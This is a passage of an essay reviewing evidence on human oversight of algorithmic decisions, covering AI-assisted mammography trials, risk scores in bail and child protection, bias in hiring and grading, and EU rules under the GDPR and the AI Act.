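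Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with only seven more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that speed, the reduction in readings saves about 970 hours.

Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. Sensitivity was higher in the AI group mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have come to light before the next screening, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers than it did, so most of the 76 would probably have appeared later or not at all.

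Screening can save a woman's life by finding a cancer early, but it leads to needless treatment when it finds one that would never have harmed her. Hernström and colleagues' data are mostly encouraging on this point. The extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Ten more were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and the number of low-grade in situ cancers, which may never spread, did not rise. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that usually grows most slowly. Later screening rounds should show whether the early detections lead to fewer advanced cancers.

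### What "non-inferior" means

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method may be than the old one, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. MASAI's margin was 20% more interval cancers with AI than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed because the upper end of that interval is below 1.20.

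The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The data are compatible with a range from about 62 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to about 32 more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction clinically relevant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately described the reduction as nonsignificant.

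The 20% margin is partly a judgement about how many extra interval cancers are acceptable in return for radiologists reading fewer scans. A health service that cannot find enough radiologists might readily accept it. A woman choosing for herself might want a stricter margin, although a shortage that delayed her screening would hurt her too.

Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Britain has been more cautious. In March 2026 the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* quoted a researcher as saying that the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI for the NHS breast screening programme.

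### What the radiologists added

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it. No group relied on AI alone, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists added to the AI's performance, or whether the combination outperformed both radiologists alone and AI alone. The trial also introduced the AI's scores, its marks on the images and the new division of reading at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

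In the full trial, the AI put 655 mammograms in its highest-risk category. Radiologists were told to recall nearly all of these women but recalled only 38.9%. If none of the other 400 or so had cancer, recalling them all would have increased false alarms by about half. This suggests that the radiologists were useful, but an AI working alone could use a stricter threshold and might recall fewer of these women.

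A second Swedish trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), came closer to testing AI alone. Two radiologists and an AI each read mammograms from 55,581 women independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it using the AI's findings and decided whether to recall the woman. The company that made the AI helped fund the study.

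| Who did the first reading | Cancers found |
| --- | --- |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

As a first reader, the AI did about as well as two radiologists. It did not flag 23 cancers that a radiologist flagged, and the radiologists did not flag 19 that the AI did. But even the "AI alone" figure depended on radiologists, who decided which women to recall. They recalled only 1,716 of the 6,002 women whose mammograms they discussed.

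*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such decisions. The researchers, some of whom worked for Google, took past mammograms from two NHS centres in London, kept the original first reader's decision, and replaced the second reader with an AI made by Google. Pairs of readers then arbitrated, making the final decision on cases their centre's rules sent them. These decisions didn't affect the women's care, which had already taken place.

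Arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8% but lowered sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%. Sensitivity was low because Warren and colleagues also counted cancers that doctors did not find until up to 39 months later. These rates imply that, among the 45,602 women, arbitration prevented about 3,900 needless recalls and lost about 117 chances to catch a cancer. Arbitration easily passes the break-even rule for accuracy, but it reduces harm only if losing one of those chances is less than about 33 times as bad as a needless recall.

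The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of these cases the original readers had missed the cancer too, so following the AI might have led to an earlier diagnosis. But in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked at the marked spot and saw nothing wrong had good grounds for dismissing the AI's finding.

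Using AI as the second reader also moves work to the arbitrators. The number of first and second readings halved for the mammograms the AI could process, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40% if an arbitration took five times as long as an ordinary reading. The benefit will be smaller where only the most senior staff can arbitrate and they are already the hardest to find.

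### When radiologists combine AI advice badly

In Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This does not necessarily conflict with MASAI, which counted results across all women, most of whom had no cancer, rather than only cases with wrong advice. Radiologists in MASAI could have made some errors by following the AI and still found more cancers overall.

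The AI's advice also differed between the two studies. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, radiologists saw a proposed rating for each mammogram and could simply copy it. In MASAI, they saw a level of risk and still had to decide whether to recall the woman. MASAI radiologists who worked in the clinic could also get outcome feedback (learning the correct answer afterwards) from follow-up tests on recalled women. Hernström and colleagues think this may have increased their trust in the AI. But the radiologists would not have learned promptly about cancers in women they had cleared.

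Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same image.

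An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow is ten times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at about 9%. If the AI reports a suspicious finding because of that same shadow, the chance is still about 9%. But if she counts the AI's report as separate evidence of equal strength, she will put the chance at about 50%.

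Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, assigning a case to either the AI or a radiologist is usually better than having a radiologist read it with the AI's help. MASAI divided the work this way only in part, using the AI to determine which mammograms got a second reader while at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

Lång and colleagues' interim figures suggest how much more work a full division might save. If no radiologist had read the mammograms that scored 1 to 7, the AI group would have needed about 15,900 readings instead of 46,345. The standard group needed 83,231. The AI group would have missed up to six more cancers but still found at least 238, more than the 203 found by standard double reading.

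There is a strong argument for letting AI clear the lowest-risk mammograms, but it assumes that the program keeps working as well as it did in the trial. If an update or a new X-ray machine made it give low scores to cancers, nobody would be looking at those images, so a clinic would need radiologists to read a random sample of them. Lång and colleagues say that the law is unsettled on AI that reads mammograms by itself, which is a practical reason to keep a radiologist for now.

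### Whether the skill lasts

Radiologists can check an AI only while they can still read mammograms well without it. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI to be safe, radiologists could come to rely on it too much. The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that started using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

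The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

The colonoscopies done with AI in the second period give this objection some support. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 22.4% of patients examined without AI in the same period and 28.4% before AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered both later figures. The doctors might also have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

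Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have lost a habit, such as searching the whole screen when no box appears to guide them. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then have both groups work without it.

MASAI provides some indirect evidence because its radiologists read both with and without AI, rolling a die before each session to decide which. Subtracting the interim results from the full results roughly shows how detection changed. With AI, detection rose from 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the first part of the trial to 7.2 in the last part, perhaps because the radiologists were learning to use the AI. Without AI, detection fell from 5.1 to 4.6, but the last part included only 59 cancers in that group, so chance could easily explain the difference.

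The die also gave the radiologists regular practice without AI, which they would lose in a clinic that used it for every mammogram. They would still need the skill for mammograms the AI cannot read. Transpara failed to score 368 mammograms in the trial, and Warren and colleagues had to exclude 8.7% of the women in their study because the AI could not handle their images, for example when they had breast implants. A clinic could keep some sessions free of AI, but it would then save less time.

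Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced radiologists, since they could learn to read mammograms with AI from the start and never become good at reading without it.

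## Officials who can overrule a score in bail, child protection and grading

Courts and child protection agencies use algorithms to score risk and let an official overrule the score. It is much harder to tell whether these officials are right than whether a radiologist is. Two years of follow-up in the MASAI trial showed which women developed cancer after a clear result, but no follow-up can show whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have committed a crime if released.

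### How a score reaches the official

In the United States, a bail judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many states give judges an algorithm's prediction of how likely the defendant is to break the rules before trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6. One predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date, and the other whether police will arrest him again. Both come from a simple points system based on facts such as his age, criminal record and current charges. If the score for a new arrest is 6, the report recommends detention. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins. The report also contains facts that the algorithm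 does not use, such as the defendant's address and a pretrial officer's notes. Judges may overrule the recommendation for any reason. They generally decide before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges overruled an algorithm's bail recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

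Child protection agencies use scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker who wants to dismiss a report with a very high score needs a supervisor's approval. In a Colorado county that ran a trial of a similar tool, workers could ignore the score without penalty.

Officials who are formally free to overrule a score may still worry about blame. If a judge releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice and he kills somebody, newspapers may name the judge, but they rarely report on a defendant who was jailed needlessly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that just before an election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote, and misconduct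 by defendants hardly changed.

A recommendation can also make it safer for a judge to be lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results suggest that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge could face for a decision, in addition to any information it provides about the defendant.

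### What happens to the people judges detain

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or get arrested again. To find out whether an algorithm would have chosen a better 80 to release, researchers need to know how everyone it chose would have behaved. But the judge detained some of those people, so nobody knows what they would have done. Researchers cannot assume they would have behaved like the defendants who were released, because the judge presumably had a reason to detain them.

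The comparison also has to use the same release rate. Otherwise a strict judge might look better at predicting misconduct because she released fewer people.

Angelova and colleagues got around the missing information by using the way the city assigns cases. Judges work rotating shifts, so among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines who gets which judge. Different judges therefore see similar defendants on average. If one judge released everybody, her cases would show how all defendants behave when free. No judge did, but some released more than 95%, so the researchers plotted the rate of defendant misconduct for each judge against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to 100%. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

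They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would miss court or be rearrested if judges released everyone. Among the people judges actually released, the figure was 15.9%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have missed court or been rearrested. So the judges may have detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released. The 9% estimate is rough, though, and sampling error alone would allow a figure as high as 20%.

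### How the judges compared with the algorithm

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though this estimate is much less certain (95% confidence interval of about 42% to 97%).

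The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Their success seems to reflect more than luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well.

The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which weakens the objection that they care about more than the algorithm does. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The objection that an arrest is not the same as a crime is harder to answer. Someone who lives where police make many arrests is more likely to be rearrested for the same behaviour. The algorithm's designers built it to predict arrests, so a study that also counts arrests may make it look better than it is.

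### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and they did not differ clearly in experience, sex, race or political party. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers tested several other characteristics, so it may be due to chance.

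A common argument for letting officials overrule a score is that they have private information, meaning facts the algorithm lacks. A judge may know, for example, that the defendant has threatened a witness. The two groups of judges used the information available to the algorithm in nearly the same way, so Angelova and colleagues looked for differences in how the groups used private information.

The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports noted an aggravating factor, both of which did predict misconduct. For defendants with the same risk score, they required money bail about 10 percentage points more often, even though the reports did not show what defendants could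 afford. The better judges more often ordered supervision, or treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and less to race. Only 28 judges answered, so these differences are tentative.

The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another very violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

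The weaker judges' misconduct rates were 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's, and their predictable use of the information in the reports explains only about one point of that gap. Much of the rest may be inconsistency, so telling judges to ignore telephone numbers would not be enough to close it. *Man and machine* (2026) also cautions that a sample of 62 judges provides only suggestive evidence about what better judges do.

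A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm could easily pick the wrong ones, even with all this data, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

### One judge with and without a score

Randomised trials can test more directly whether a score helps a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial randomised which cases the judge decided with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, and the recommendation that came with it. The judge then either required cash bail or released the defendant on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The percentages below come from the trial's counts of decisions and recommendations.

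| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Randomisation removes much of the problem of missing outcomes. Suppose researchers randomly split 2,000 defendants into two equal groups, and the judge sees the score for only one group. Each group should contain about the same unknown number of people, *N*, who would behave well if released without bail. If the judge releases 700 of these people without the score and 720 with it, she needlessly requires bail from *N* − 700 people in the first group and *N* − 720 in the second. That is 20 fewer people with the score, whatever *N* is. Researchers can directly count the people who misbehaved after release, so they can compare the judge's total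 errors with and without the score.

Seeing the score made the judge agree with it slightly more often but did not make her decisions more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone tended to be worse than the judge's, whether or not she had seen the score. The score would have made significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

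The score alone decided no case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have performed by itself. The range was narrow enough to be useful partly because the score was usually harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. Among the cases in which the judge had not seen the score, they disagreed in 284. In 195 of those, the judge had released the defendant without cash bail, so the researchers could see what happened after the release.

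These results seem to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges did worse than an algorithm. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge, who may have been unusually good. This could explain the difference.

The studies also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, which tests how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, including the risk cut-off the county chose for recommending bail. If most defendants would behave well, a stricter cut-off usually adds more cases of needless bail than it prevents cases of misconduct. A score could therefore rank defendants better than most judges do and still lead to worse recommendations. An official who overrules it may then be correcting the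 cut-off rather than the prediction.

### Child protection workers and a faulty score

Workers on a child protection hotline hear what the caller says, which usually gives them important information that the algorithm lacks. In Allegheny County they also have access to hundreds of facts about each family, and since August 2016 a tool has condensed these into a score from 1 to 20. The tool predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will place the child in foster care. If the predicted risk of foster care reaches 18, the tool marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

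After the tool went live, staff discovered that a fault had been feeding it wrong information, often by recording zeros where a family had a history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen. Most of the scores workers had seen were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault let the researchers study errors in real cases, which no ethics board would have let them introduce deliberately.

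Workers sent investigators to 66% of the families that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and to 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore followed wrong advice somewhat less often, even though rejecting it took more effort.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others. Families who should have had a mandatory mark were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right.

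The workers probably did not notice that the tool was broken. They had the call and the correct records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed, so their own judgement was good in the cases where the score was wrong. New staff who have always had a score might check the records less. If the records had been wrong, the workers could have corrected them only from the call.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not run an experiment. They measured error against the score the tool should have shown, but that score is also a prediction, so a family with a correctly calculated low score might still need help. But the workers clearly paid attention to the tool, because they investigated more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones once they had it, while the total share they investigated stayed at about 45%.

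### What happened to children when workers saw a score

Grimon and Mills tested whether a similar tool protects children, in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in Colorado from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted foster care placement within two years. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation, so the teams always had information that the score left out.

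Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the agency's decisions affect less than its own files. They combined six kinds of hospital visit, including those for injuries and drug exposure, into one index. Children whose teams could see the score did 0.05 standard deviations better on the index (*p* = 0.046). They had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (*p* = 0.068), or roughly 13 per 100 children instead of 17.

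This evidence is promising but not conclusive. The overall result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of the six kinds of visit reached it separately, although all six moved in the right direction. The researchers chose the six in advance but not the way of combining them, although other ways gave similar results. The trial detected no change in how often people reported the children again, but it might have been too small to find one.

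The teams investigated about the same share of families with the score as without it, and no larger a share of the high-scoring ones, so they were not simply following it. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Grimon and Mills found signs in the teams' notes that the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and let them give more attention to what had changed. If a family with a long record had a visit last month, another would add little, but a new boyfriend in the house might justify one even if the score was low.

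Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, which would make this a case of human–AI synergy. This estimate comes from a simulation, because letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically impossible. Unlike the bail judges, who mostly read a form and decided by themselves, the Colorado workers had a detailed new allegation and discussed it until they all agreed. Their private information helped partly because the tool's designers had left it to them to weigh that information.

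### Whether reviewers correct bias

A common argument for human review is that reviewers will notice when an algorithm discriminates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a 2025 experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

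The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who used the fair AI made choices that were less gender-biased, though their own prejudices still affected them. Using a fair system therefore protected applicants better than having a person check an unfair one. In interviews, participants said they wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

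Discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. Suppose an AI recommends 60% of qualified men but only 50% of equally qualified women. A manager who reviews 20 qualified women would see about 10 recommended, instead of the 12 expected under equal treatment. A shortfall of two could easily be chance, and each rejection might look reasonable by itself. Someone who audited thousands of recommendations would find the gap quickly, without overruling any of them.

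Reviewers can also add bias through the advice they choose to follow. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc called this selective adherence in a 2023 paper on Dutch public-sector decisions. The 904 participants in one experiment were more likely to follow negative advice about a person when it matched a stereotype about that person's ethnic group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

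The pattern did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. But they had no similar group of officials from before the scandal, so civil servants may simply differ from the public.

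*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges in real bail cases ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Albright found that the recommendations therefore widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

A score can also restrain an official's bias. Without it, the Colorado teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores far more often than other children with similar scores, a gap that nearly disappeared when the teams had the score. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not clearly widen or narrow racial gaps. About a third of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the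 algorithm would have, and the judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer.

### The same wrong mark with two labels

In bail and child protection, an official can defend an override by citing information the algorithm lacked, but teachers checking a mark often have everything they need on the page. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. The study randomly varied whether the label attributed the mark to an AI or a person, and whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. The teachers could then change the mark.

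According to Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers took part. One exercise had five parts, four of them ticked as correct. The points added up to eight, but the mark shown was five. A teacher could find the error with simple arithmetic, without special knowledge of the student or of AI.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's revised mark was from the correct one. For marks that were originally too harsh, this gap was 22% larger when the label said an AI had given the mark than when it said a colleague had, The Educator reports in *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

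Since only the label differed, the teachers' beliefs about who had given the mark must have caused the gap. It is less certain why this happened only with harsh marks. A teacher may put a colleague's harsh mark down to a bad mood or a dislike of the student, and feel free to correct it. If she thinks a computer gave the mark, she may assume that it has no moods and applied the rules strictly, and so look for a fault in the work that would justify the mark. A generous mark does not raise the same suspicion of unfairness, and many teachers may be reluctant to take points away from a student whoever awarded them, so the label would make less difference.

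The result also differs from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's finding that people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. The human marker in the Greek experiment was another teacher, whom participants probably saw as an equal. People may defer to an AI more than to a colleague but no more than to someone they consider an authority.

Megalokonomou told Monash University, in *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, that teachers are deferring to AI. That fits the result for harsh marks, but a general tendency to defer should also have made teachers less likely to correct lenient AI marks. A school could try hiding the source of a mark until the teacher has checked it. This would remove the label's effect, but it would not help teachers who don't add up the points even when the mark comes from a colleague. Asking teachers to mark the work before they see any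 score would deal with both problems, but it would take up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

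## Laws that require a human reviewer

Many laws depend on a human reviewer to protect people affected by an algorithm's decisions, even though officials often overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. Some of these laws restrict fully automated decisions, while others require organisations to put a competent person in charge of the system. The European Union has one law of each kind.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

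The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

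Under the GDPR, a person who consents to an automated decision gives up human review before the decision but can still demand it afterwards. This is sensible because she may not have understood the risk when she agreed but will notice if a bank turns her down. However, she has to request the review herself. Consent must also be freely given, so a bank would struggle to rely on the consent of applicants who had no other way to apply.

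According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023. The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) concerned a woman known as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

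The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

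After this ruling, a lender cannot exempt a score from Article 22 just by having an employee sign each refusal. But the CJEU did not set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and the overall rate of agreement between decisions and scores could be misleading. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have low scores. The bank refuses 97 of them, and also refuses 300 of the other 900 for other reasons. Its decisions match the score only about 70% of the time, but it refuses almost everyone with a low score. A regulator would need to look at the low-scoring applicants separately.

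### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some medical devices and many systems used in hiring, education, credit and policing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. For a hiring tool, the software company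 would have to build in a way to reject a ranking, and the employer would have to assign a trained reviewer with the authority to reject one.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name one. They point out that the provider controls only some of the causes of the bias. It can change the screen and the instructions, but the deployer determines how many cases a reviewer handles, how tired she gets and whether anyone holds her responsible for mistakes.

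Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will try to meet the duty just by displaying a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, because general warnings have had mixed results in experiments. They prefer to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias, and they want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research. This reading would be hard to enforce, because one wrong decision does not show that the reviewer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. A provider could also make reviewers so suspicious that they reject good outputs.

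None of these oversight duties applied yet in late 2026. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

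### Green's objections

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk scores. Of these, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

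Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one, although the SCHUFA ruling, which came a year later, has made this harder in the EU. Giving officials discretion helps only if they can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and Green cites a study in which London police judged about three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. He also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and research suggesting that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

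Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight that the policies call for. This claim is too general, since, as he acknowledges, child protection workers in Pennsylvania corrected many of a faulty tool's errors. But his criticism of the laws does not depend on it. A legislature that relies on human review to make a dangerous system acceptable ought to have evidence that the review works, and Green found that the policies rarely cited any.

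Green's second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score is worth using only if it can change a sentence, in which case it needs to be good enough to rely on.

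Oversight can also shift blame onto junior staff. Green describes how Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed the people using it. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. His criticism of the investigation was fair, because a match that is right once in 25 times might be a useful lead but doesn't justify an arrest. But the department's leaders chose to use a system with that record, and Green argues that they should have to answer for that choice.

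Green thinks his second objection would hold even if reviewers were excellent. A reviewer who corrects every false match makes facial recognition more accurate, but people who oppose police surveillance of a whole neighbourhood object to more than its mistakes.

### Approval before anyone uses the system

Green would replace oversight rules with a two-stage process. First, an agency must justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm. It must show that the use should not be banned outright, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. If the agency plans to rely on human review, it must test the people and the algorithm together, first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would do the job. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan.

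Green would leave a decision to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, he would leave it mainly to the algorithm. In mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

The approval stage has precedents. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. They must first publish a report on how they plan to use it, which the council discusses at a public meeting. Green suggests that American state and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal and respond to public comments.

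The main practical difficulty is getting good evidence. Even the large study of bail judges could not reliably identify which judges should be free to overrule the algorithm, and a small welfare office could not run a study that size. Reviewers may also behave differently in a short experiment than after a year on the job, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring them after the experiment ends. A council might also approve a system that most voters like but that treats a minority badly.

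Even so, Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. An agency that cannot test whether its reviewers catch errors should not cite their presence as a reason to trust the system.

### What review offers the individual

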